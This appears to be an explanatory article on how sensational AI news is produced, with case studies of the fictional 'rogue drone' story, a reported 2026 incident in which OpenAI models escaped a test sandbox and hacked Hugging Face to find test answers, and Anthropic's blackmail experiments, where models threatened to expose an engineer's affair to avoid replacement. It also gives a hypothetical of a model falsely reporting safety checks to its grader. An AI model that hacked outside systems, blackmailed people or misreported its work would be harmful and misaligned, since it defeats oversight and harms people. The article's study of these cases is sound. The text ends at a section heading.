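# Sensational AI news: the incentives behind it, and how readers can tell reporting from persuasion

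## How an AI story is made, and what separates reporting, opinion and promotion

Sensational AI news is coverage that makes a development in artificial intelligence look more dangerous or more wonderful than the evidence supports. Computer scientists complained about it well before ChatGPT. Nielsen recalls in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University spoke of an "AI misinformation epidemic". OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and online coverage took off in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and Google announced a rival, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*.

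Critics use "hype" for claims about a technology's power or promise that go beyond the evidence given, and "criti-hype" for criticism or alarm that takes those exaggerated powers for granted and so advertises them. According to The Daily Beast's *Generative AI Isn't Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster*, both camps find the technology mind-blowing and disagree only on whether it will improve our lives or ruin them. A story can become either hype or criti-hype without anyone lying, because many people handle it before it reaches the reader.

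### From the paper to the feed

An AI story usually starts with a research paper, a company's blog post, a resignation or a leak. The person or company behind it has the first chance to shape the story. Scientists write the paper's title and abstract, and a company picks which test results to publish. An employee who resigns decides whether to explain why publicly, and a leaker chooses which pages to hand over and to whom.

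One paper illustrates the later steps. In June 2025, a team at the MIT Media Lab led by Nataliya Kosmyna released "Your Brain on ChatGPT". According to *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025), 54 people aged 18 to 39 wrote essays like those American college applicants write, one group with ChatGPT, one with Google search and one with no tools. An EEG recorded electrical activity from 32 brain regions through the scalp. The ChatGPT group had the lowest brain engagement. In a later session, members of that group had to rewrite one of their essays without the tool, and they remembered little of the original. Only 18 people came back for that session, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

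Some of the exaggeration was already in the paper. According to its abstract, users of large language models (the software behind ChatGPT) "consistently under-performed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. A critic quoted by the Marketing AI Institute called this line very misleading because the four-month comparison rests on about nine people.

A press office usually comes next, and its staff can drop a sample size or add a promise that the scientists never made. Kosmyna's team did some of the press office's work themselves, on the project's website. They had released the paper as a preprint, before peer review. In the *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they wrote that they did this to get wider feedback faster. Kosmyna gave Time magazine a more political reason, the fear that within six to eight months some policymaker would decide "let's do GPT kindergarten".

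The reporter chooses whom to call, which finding to lead with, and whether to put the caveats in the second paragraph or the twentieth. The Inquirer included sceptics' objections that EEG connectivity doesn't necessarily show poor thinking and that the essays had no consequences for the people writing them. An editor, who sets the length and the deadline, can cut the paragraph containing those objections.

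The next step is the headline, which someone other than the reporter often writes. Some outlets choose between candidates by click-through rate, the share of people who see a headline and click on it. The Decoder's article *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns* opens with a study that "suggests" something about writing assistants. The headline turns that suggestion into a warning and attributes it to MIT rather than to the researchers. The blog post *Digging into "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* collected three more such headlines, including "ChatGPT Use Linked to Cognitive Decline" and "AI shortcuts are already making kids lazy", though the youngest people in the study were 18.

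Syndication comes next. Sites republish or rewrite one another's articles, and each can trim the text or change the headline. TechNewsWorld repeated Kosmyna's kindergarten remark from Time, and another site reposted the TechNewsWorld article under a headline containing the word "harm". Kosmyna's team had asked people, "especially if you are a journalist", not to use that word, along with "stupid", "dumb" and "brain rot". By 21 June, the programmer Simon Willison had quoted the request and noted that the paper had "attracted a lot of low quality coverage" (Willison, 2025). The team has since added "passivity" and "trimming" to the list of words on its page.

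The last stage is the social feed, where researchers have the least control over how their work is described. Users share a headline, with or without the article, and the platform's ranking software determines how many people see it. According to Make Tech Easier, headlines and posts had within days reduced the study to the single claim that ChatGPT "makes you stupid". Kosmyna told the Inquirer that the study had not set out to measure that.

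### What newsrooms earn, and from whom

News outlets depend on advertising, subscriptions, visitors from search engines and social platforms, and fees from companies that license their articles. They guide their decisions with engagement metrics, which track clicks, views, shares, reading time and sign-ups.

Publishers are losing visitors from search. Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results, and UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as much as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports the effect on the owner of CNET and PCMag, where many general readers get technology news. Google referrals fell about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after a fall of about 23% a year earlier, leaving the company with roughly half the search visitors it had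 two years before. Its chief executive told analysts, "We're not planning on a search recovery."

Other publishers are in a similar position but have responded in different ways. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) describes a magazine company whose licensing income from Apple News, AI companies and others grew fast enough to cover what it lost in digital advertising, though it is still cutting 195 jobs. The New York Times relies mainly on subscribers, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026). Digital subscriptions make up about 55% of its income, based on revenue figures in two trade publications, Japan's Media Innovation (2026) and Poland's Press.pl (2026).

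| Publisher, third quarter of 2026 | Audience | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis (CNET, PCMag, IGN) | Google referrals down about 37% | Advertising and performance marketing down 7.7%, to $186 million | Rijo |
| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly visitors down from 187 to 161 million | Revenue down 7.4%, to $519.2 million | Rijo |
| People Inc. (PEOPLE, Investopedia) | Visits to main sites down 26% | Digital advertising down 8%; licensing up 49%, to $52.7 million | Rijo |
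| The New York Times | 13.76 million subscribers, after 420,000 new digital ones | Digital subscriptions up 14.6%, to $421.3 million | Owen; Media Innovation |

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, a firm that measures traffic for thousands of client sites. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. Total page views fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal, so the figures don't show the news business dying. But readers increasingly come through email, apps and the outlets' own pages, and publishers have to attract them there.

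Publishing quickly and often pays. Suppose an outlet earns $10 per thousand page views. A reporter who rewrites a company's announcement in an hour and draws 20,000 views brings in $200. An investigation that takes three weeks, or 120 hours, would need 2.4 million views to earn as much per hour. Publishing late also costs money. "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace," the journalism professor Marisa Porto said in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Porto thinks what's missing is follow-up reporting on whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it.

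Alarming stories also seem to attract more readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology coverage, gathers some examples. A Guardian journalist tweeted that a piece on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. Microsoft's technology chief called a New York Times story about a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot one of the paper's most-read ever. Because people are more likely to publicize successes than alarming articles that few people read, these examples suggest an incentive but don't measure it.

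Subscriptions weaken the incentive to chase clicks, but they may give editors a reason not to annoy subscribers. About 17% of people worldwide pay for online news, and 10% in the UK, according to One Man and His Blog (2026), which covered the launch of the Reuters Institute's yearly survey. They pay mostly for distinctive content, but also to support outlets that share their values. Licensing income comes partly from AI companies, so some newsrooms sell to the firms they report on, while the Times has spent $36.7 million since 2024 on lawsuits over generative AI.

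Reporters covering technical subjects on deadline need someone who can explain them quickly, and the people who know a new model best tend to work for the company that built it. Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of AI articles centered on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The data is old, but it shows that this reliance on industry predates ChatGPT.

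Reporters also pick up their sources' vocabulary. In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, an episode of the public-radio programme On the Media, a former San Francisco reporter recalls filing quick stories full of the industry's own words, such as "ride share" for a service in which people pay a driver. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, complains in *The AI stories we tell* (2026) that reporters use "AI" as a catch-all without saying which technology they mean, and that this vagueness benefits the companies. In reporters' defence, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow News that if the heads of AI firms announce that their product will put most people out of work, asking about it is part of the job.

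### Four kinds of text, and one event told three ways

A news report is an article whose stated purpose is to establish what happened, with sources the reader can identify. An opinion article argues for a view, whether or not the outlet labels it as opinion. Promotion is content that someone makes or pays for to advance a product, company, cause or policy, so it includes both a company's launch post and a campaign group's video about extinction. Sponsored content is promotion in the format of an ordinary article, post or video. A disclosure states who paid for a text, or what interest its author or publisher has in the subject.

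Reporting, opinion and promotion can overlap. Wirecutter, the New York Times' product-review site, has the stated purpose of informing readers, but part of its income comes from referral fees when they buy products it recommends. A disclosure lets readers take that into account.

Inside any of these types, writers frame. Framing is the choice of what to stress, whom to quote and which words to use, and it steers how readers understand the facts. Here is an invented event. A city tries out an AI system on 1,000 applications for housing benefit. The average wait falls from nine days to two. The software gets 60 decisions wrong. Staff catch 52 of the errors, and eight families receive letters refusing them money they are owed. One newspaper runs this:

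> Families refused housing money after city turns to AI. Eight families opened letters turning them down for help they were owed, after a machine judged their cases. "It decided we didn't matter," one mother said.

Another runs this:

> AI cuts benefit wait from nine days to two. Families in need are getting answers a week sooner, thanks to a digital assistant that read 1,000 applications. "This is what public service can look like," said the company's chief executive.

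And a third:

> Answers come faster in city's AI trial, with errors in 6% of cases. Staff caught most of the errors, but eight families received wrong refusals. The city did not count its employees' own errors before the trial.

The numbers in the first two versions are all correct, but each writer left out whatever would have weakened the story and quoted someone to say the rest. The mother's quotation also gives the software an attitude towards her family. This is anthropomorphic wording, which attributes human thoughts, wishes or intentions to a machine. The third version also frames the story, since it leads with speed and turns eight families into part of a percentage. But it tells readers that the old error rate is missing, and without that rate nobody can tell whether the trial made things worse.

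### Purpose and truth

Whether a text tries to persuade is a separate question from whether its claims are true. People often confuse the two, usually by assuming that propaganda must be false or that a calm tone is a sign of careful reporting.

Weiss-Blatt's Freethink article sets out to persuade. It argues that journalists who pass on warnings of AI catastrophe should report who funds the people giving them. Several of its facts are of the kind a reader can look up, for instance that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. A reader can reject the argument and keep the fact. (The same article has "doomsayers" trying to stop AI's builders "by any means necessary", and no record will settle that one.)

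The site Geeks Around Globe has a page about the MIT study that reads like an explainer, with percentages and short definitions, but it describes the effect of using ChatGPT as "a kind of brain shrinkage". The study used EEG, which records electrical activity and cannot show a brain getting smaller.

A writer's purpose still matters when judging whether a claim is true, because people who want to persuade have a reason to leave things out. Kosmyna's worry about kindergartens doesn't change what the electrodes recorded, but it is a fair reason to read the abstract more carefully and look for the sample size.

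### Simon's cycle

A news cycle is the days in which outlets repeat, extend and react to the same story. Warzel describes reporters "swarming" to a subject because it fills their own feeds and so feels as if the whole world is talking about it. In a 2023 interview with Columbia Journalism Review, Felix Simon, then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a longer pattern that begins when a new technology arrives with expectations and promises. Coverage then splits into two extremes, one announcing the apocalypse for some industry or for democracy, the other promising "all kinds of utopias". After a few months reporters turn to real-world effects, and "the cycle starts to cool off again".

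Researchers have studied the first stage more closely. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), in the International Journal of Communication, looks for the origins of the chatbot hype in company websites, posts by prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles whose writers interviewed such figures. The second stage fits the headlines of early 2023 well enough. The model is weakest on the third stage, which came as a remark in an interview, without a test or a firm timetable, and is based on a single technology that arrives once. AI companies release something new every few weeks, so new promises appear before the sober articles about the previous ones are due. Sober coverage of the MIT study did come quickly, as the Inquirer's article, which included caveats, appeared on 2 July, eleven days after Willison's note. Simon has since sounded less hopeful about AI coverage as a whole, telling Straight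 Arrow News that reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

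## "Going rogue": a drone attack that never happened and a real incident in 2026

The MIT experiment took place, and people argued about how it was described. But in late spring 2023, news sites in several countries ran a story about a military drone attack that never happened.

On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, hosted a conference on air combat in London. Its nearly 70 speakers included Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarized the talks for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. One passage, which Willison (2023) copied onto his blog, described "one simulated test" of an AI-enabled drone. In that account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each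 strike. The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred outcome. The AI "then decided" that the operator's refusals were interfering with its mission, and it attacked the operator in the simulation.

If a system earns points only for destroying missile sites, it misses out on points each time a person refuses a strike, and getting rid of that person raises its score. AI researchers had worried about badly specified goals of this kind for years, so the story sounded plausible to people who knew the subject as well as to people who had only seen the films.

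### From summary to headline to correction

The passage spread on 1 June, when Willison and a writer at the US political site Daily Kos both posted it. The Daily Kos post was titled *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, although in the summary the drone attacks its operator and there is no mention of a commanding officer. Other sites used headlines in which the drone "kills" the operator, and some didn't make clear that nobody had died even in the story. According to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*, the story caused alarm in both the specialist and the mass media because it seemed to confirm *Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

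Hamilton then contacted the society's magazine, AEROSPACE, to say that he "misspoke" and that the "rogue AI drone simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said in an update that Daily Kos reproduced, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. By Friday 2 June the Air Force was also denying the story, according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) dates a newspaper report of the retraction to 3 June. The retraction came about two days after the first wave of posts.

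The two denials blame different people. The Air Force said the remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", which puts the fault on whoever repeated them. Hamilton blamed his own choice of words. The published summary supports Hamilton's account, since it describes a test, and reporters who copied it had not removed any context. Both Hamilton and the Air Force also had a reason to want the story gone. But his talk had been the only evidence for the test, so once he took it back, no evidence contradicted the denial.

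Everyone who handled the story had some reason not to stop and check it. A conference speaker wants an example the audience will remember. A society that publishes highlights of its own event wants people to read them. A reporter who finds a senior officer's remarks on a respectable body's website can write a frightening story with a named, high-ranking source without calling anyone.

Whether a page was corrected depended on who controlled it. Willison and Daily Kos added the update to their existing posts, so anybody following an old link would see it. The car site Jalopnik, which had repeated the story, ran a separate article, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, and got the society's name wrong in it. Fox News changed its headline, but the page's web address still contains the old claim. A copy on another site, *US military AI drone simulation kills operator*,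 still had its original headline in May 2024, almost a year later. These examples are too few to establish what share of readers learned of the retraction, but they show that copies can stay unchanged after an outlet corrects its own page. People who had only seen the headline in a feed on 1 June had not opened a page where they could later find a correction.

### The incident of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. An AI agent is software that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models it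 offers to the public, was still checking whether customers' data had been affected, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know whose AI was responsible.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI was its own. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. For the test, it had turned off safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

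OpenAI revised its account as it learned more. On 28 July it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype, never meant for sale and since deactivated, and that the models had also used a small number of accounts on other services. On 26 August it published a fuller version, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own report the same day.

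Both companies came out of the incident rather well, which is a fair reason to distrust the tone of their joint announcement but not much reason to doubt the break-in. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, says that OpenAI could show off "unprecedented, frightening capability while playing the responsible adult", and that Hugging Face could promote open collaboration. OpenAI's statement ends with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. But Hugging Face had described the damage and gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it wasn't trying to please a partner at that point.

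### Where the word "rogue" came from

Some of the first headlines stayed close to what the companies had published. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) is nearly a paraphrase, although OpenAI had written of several models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* correctly uses the plural. Fortune went further the same afternoon with *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), a headline in which the models escape a secure test environment "in order to cheat on an evaluation". OpenAI had used the word "cheat", but Fortune added "secretly", which suggests a plan to avoid being seen, while OpenAI's statement described a search for answers.

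By the next day Fortune had switched to "rogue", in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. Several outlets attributed the word to the company. The German broadcaster DW ran Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The first sentence of Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) begins "OpenAI said on Tuesday" and describes an agent that "went rogue during a security test". Scientific American's headline, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, presented the announcement as a confession, and the article added that the agent "ran amok". NPR's headline was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

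OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain the word "rogue". These outlets didn't invent a quotation, since nobody put the word in quotation marks as the company's own, but someone who reads "OpenAI says" will reasonably think that OpenAI used it.

The evidence suggests that journalists introduced the word "rogue", and that OpenAI benefited without having to suggest it. This weakens part of a popular criticism of the coverage. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that the companies' message was "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model", and that reporters on deadline had repeated it. His criticism fits the general tone of OpenAI's announcement better. OpenAI used "hyperfocused", a word that normally describes a person, under a title in which OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address" an incident, as if it had happened to both of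 them.

Other critics thought that the word hid OpenAI's decisions. On the blog of the security-software company Bitdefender, the security writer Graham Cluley reports a complaint by the AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio. Salvaggio objects that writing that models "went rogue" lets people leave out that OpenAI removed the safety blocks and ran the test on a machine "with a live network connection". Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, agrees and holds OpenAI responsible, although he uses "went rogue" himself a few paragraphs earlier when summarizing the facts. Salvaggio's account omits that OpenAI had restricted the test machines' network access and that the models found a way around the restriction. The restriction was too weak, which is a serious failing, but a different one from leaving network access unrestricted.

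Experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the wrong word. On 22 July Scientific American published a second article, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which examined the language it had used in the first. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the model hadn't gone rogue because "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted as long as it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and didn't imply that the model had developed malicious goals. He said breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. He and Woodward disagree more about what counts as obeying an instruction than about what the models did.

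### One word for a fiction and a fact

The 2023 story about a "rogue" drone turning on its operator described a test that nobody had run, but in 2026 a "rogue" agent did break into a company, which then had to rebuild parts of its systems. People mentioned the films both times. Under Hugging Face's notice, one reader commented that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2".

A reader who had learned from the drone story to dismiss any headline with "rogue" in it would have dismissed a real break-in, and some people apparently did something similar. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied, and calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.) Readers can just as easily make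 the opposite mistake, since anyone who remembers the summer of 2026 may find the next invented drone story more believable.

The two stories had very different evidence behind them. The drone story came from one speaker, with no date, place or name for the test. In the Hugging Face story, the victim published its own account first, a company admitted responsibility despite some harm to itself, and outsiders investigated. Readers can't tell this difference from the word "rogue". The later section on readers' signals covers whether wording is any use as a warning sign.

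### The Associated Press and its critics

The argument about wording peaked that September, amid warnings about human extinction. On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, a manual that many English-language newsrooms follow, posted a reminder on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." The AP advised writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics. *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) had announced the same rule earlier, along with one against gendered pronouns for AI. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes a longer AI chapter in the May 2026 edition, with a new entry on AI agents that tells journalists to explain what a particular agent is for.

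Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected objections from people at AI companies for the technology site Futurism. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should be making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that "AIs *clearly* think and understand", and that a definition of thinking is bad if it excludes systems that can solve famous mathematical problems. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. All three work for firms that gain when the public thinks of their products as minds. That incentive is relevant, but it doesn't refute their arguments. Landymore's article is hardly neutral either. It uses "fumed" for Rozenshtein and "averred" for Ball, and its headline describes three fairly ordinary posts as a meltdown.

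The AP's post mixes a claim about what AI systems are with advice about how to write about them. The critics mostly attacked the claim, but the advice can be sound without it. Even if models do want things, a reporter has good reason to avoid writing "the model wanted" because the reporter usually can't check whether it's true.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a column of 22 October by Anika Collier Navaroli, defends the AP on grounds of accountability. Navaroli argues that when companies give their products human traits, they draw attention away from the flaws and limits that people designed into them, and that journalists who borrow the language make the problem worse. Navaroli says reporters should instead explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. For comparison, the column opens with a child in Navaroli's family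 who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would report that the child had "escaped containment". The comparison is a good joke about inflated vocabulary but an odd argument against human words, because a child really does want to play *Roblox*, and Navaroli credits this one with "a ton of motivation".

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes a stronger argument about accountability. Saying that a system "decided" makes responsibility look less clear than saying that a company set up, tested and released a model whose limits it knew. That could matter a good deal in a case like Hugging Face's, where the law is unsettled. The hacker and security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that under current law it matters whether someone hacks a website *knowingly*.

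In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and Nanna Inie ask for more accurate language about AI in science, journalism and everyday speech. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises writers to describe software by its function, treat the people who use it as the ones who act, and drop grand metaphors about thought. Bender and Inie admit that the results can be clunky and longer than the usual shorthand, but they think slowing down may be a good thing.

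### When "deceive" is the short way to say it

The best reply to all this concerns accuracy and doesn't depend on machines having feelings. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," Shevlin wrote. People say that a chess program wants to trade queens because this helps them guess its next move, and they don't think the program is upset when it loses. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals to predict its behaviour.

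In a hypothetical case, a coding program reports that it has run a set of safety checks, but its log shows that it ran none. Over hundreds of trials, it makes this false report mainly when another program is about to grade its work. "The program deceives its grader" describes the pattern in five words. "The program makes mistakes" would be wrong, because mistakes wouldn't depend on the grader. "The program produces false reports of completed checks at a higher rate when a grader will read them" is accurate but too long for an editor to keep. A rule against the verb "deceives" would push journalists towards wording that is longer or less accurate.

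Readers can't tell from the short version how literally to take the verb. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper on this problem by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, who call it strategic polysemy. Terms such as "agent", "alignment" and "hallucination" have a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one, and carry both at once. "Deceive" works in the same way. To a researcher it can mean a measured pattern of false outputs, while someone reading the headline may picture a villain. The campaign group EPIC lists such headlines in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, including "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself".

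In the New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) is more relaxed about some of this and considers it harmless to say "you" to a chatbot or to say that a dog loves its owner. Weatherby worries about words like "cheat", which AI researchers use among themselves and which then turn up in headlines and policy proposals. Davis likewise argues in a trade-press column, *AI needs a new vocabulary*, that language about intentions and emotions can exaggerate the threat.

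The Hugging Face incident is hard to describe without misleading readers about who did what. Bender and Inie want people to be the ones who act, but "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would suggest that somebody at OpenAI chose the target, and by the company's account nobody did. "The AI went rogue" leaves out the staff who switched off the safeguards. A sentence can include both the company's decision and the software's action: "OpenAI ran a test without its usual safeguards, and the software it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems." That is nine words longer than DW's headline, and it still has software breaking into something. But investigators can confirm a break-in from logs, which are much less useful for checking "secretly" or "rogue", because those words hint at a motive.

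### How common such language is

The quarrel over the AP's post might suggest that news articles are full of thinking, wanting machines. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026) measured this in 18,032 articles about AI from 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, published between 2022 and 2024. The researchers used software to pick out 1,631 articles that were mainly about large language models. In those they found 2,188 sentences with a model as the grammatical subject, and then read and classified the sentences by hand. They kept two things apart. A sentence is agentic if it presents the model as doing something, as in "ChatGPT wrote the essay". It is mentalistic if it also gives the model a human-like mind, as in "ChatGPT knows the answer". (Both examples are invented.)

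About 45.5% of the articles on language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% (roughly 144 articles, or 0.8% of the whole collection) used wording that attributed mental states to it. The researchers found no sentences that described a model as having emotions. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied how often news writers pair "AI" and "ChatGPT" with verbs such as "think" and "know", and also found this language rarer than they had expected.

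The articles in the 2026 study stop in 2024, before agents were breaking into companies. The study looks at sentences with the model as the subject, so it would miss most uses of a phrase like "OpenAI's rogue agent". It also counts articles rather than readers, and one alarming headline can reach more people than a hundred dull ones. Still, it is better evidence about ordinary coverage than a list of the worst headlines from one week in July.

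In its breakdown by outlet, The New York Times, Singapore's Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mentalistic wording disproportionately often, while an outlet's region made no detectable difference. This suggests the wording depends on house style and editors' habits, which a stylebook can change. Only about 6% of the sentences stated that a model lacked some ability to act or think. Some of the wording that made chatbots sound most human came from critics of the technology, who called them "bullshitters".

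## The blackmail experiment and the video retitled "murder"

A year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, its rival Anthropic published a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer. The test took up less than a page of the model's system card, a long safety report released with the model in May 2025, but it was in the headlines by the next day.

Anthropic made Claude Opus 4 the assistant of an invented company and let it read the company's emails. These implied that the company would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as having the same values, and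 more often when they implied that the values differed.

The same passage gives the limits of the result. The model strongly preferred milder methods when they were available, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, so the researchers designed the scenario to leave it only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. Elsewhere in the card, they called such extreme acts "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and wrote that they didn't seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary use. The 84% is the share of runs within one scenario, while "rare" seems to describe how seldom the researchers found a scenario that produced such acts, so the two needn't conflict.

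### Sixteen models and an executive called Kyle

In June, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models, including its own and those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), whose headline is one of those EPIC objects to, describes the study in detail. Each model handled a company's email and in many versions had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. One email showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model, and another revealed his affair. In some versions, further emails showed colleagues failing to talk Kyle out of the plan, so the model had reason to rule out persuasion.

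The high rates in the table come from Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), and the three low rates come from TechCrunch's *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

| Model | Company | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
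| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12%, in an adapted scenario |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9%, in an adapted scenario |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1%, in an adapted scenario |

Nolan calls DeepSeek's 79% the lowest rate, which is true only among the five models in that article. According to iAfrica, the researchers had left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because both misread the original instructions. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody until the researchers wrote a version of the scenario for it.

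Control runs suggest the result isn't just noise. Salib reports that without a threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone, and the only lapse was one leak of confidential information in a hundred runs. Another test undermines the popular claim that models do these things to save themselves. In that test, the models faced no threat of replacement, but their employer had changed direction in a way that conflicted with their assigned goal. All 16 models leaked documents to a competitor in at least some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others.

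The paper openly states that the experiments "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real jobs usually offer more ways out. It also stresses that models from different companies behaved alike, so the fault wasn't peculiar to one developer. That is a fair reading of the high rates, and a convenient one for Anthropic, because the blackmail story had been about Claude in May and was about the whole industry after June.

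### Four headlines in May, two in June

Fortune's first article on the subject was *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025). The headline left out that the engineer was fictional, that the researchers had removed the model's other options, how often the threat occurred, and why they ran the test. The summary directly below it included the words "a fictional test", so readers who opened the page could quickly learn that the scenario was invented.

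The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* left out the same four things. Its present tense also makes blackmail sound like the model's habit, when the model usually pleaded instead. Again, the article's first sentence explained that the blackmail had occurred in testing and that it happened "sometimes".

Entrepreneur's headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down*, puts the reader in the place of the fictional engineer. It also replaces the 84% figure with "likely", turning a result from the experiment into a forecast for people who close an app.

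Of the four headlines, only PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the rate, "84% of rollouts", using a specialist term for runs of a test. The headline also quoted an independent safety researcher as saying that the model "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model". The quote came from outside testers at Apollo Research, who were describing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic attributed most of their findings to that version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a problem it believed it had largely fixed before release.

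By June the claim had widened to cover the whole industry. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, wrote for the technology site eWeek that every major model had resorted to blackmail. o4-mini did so in 1% of runs, in a scenario adapted for it. TechCrunch's headline used "most" instead of "all", which fits the figures much better.

### The objection that Anthropic wrote a thriller

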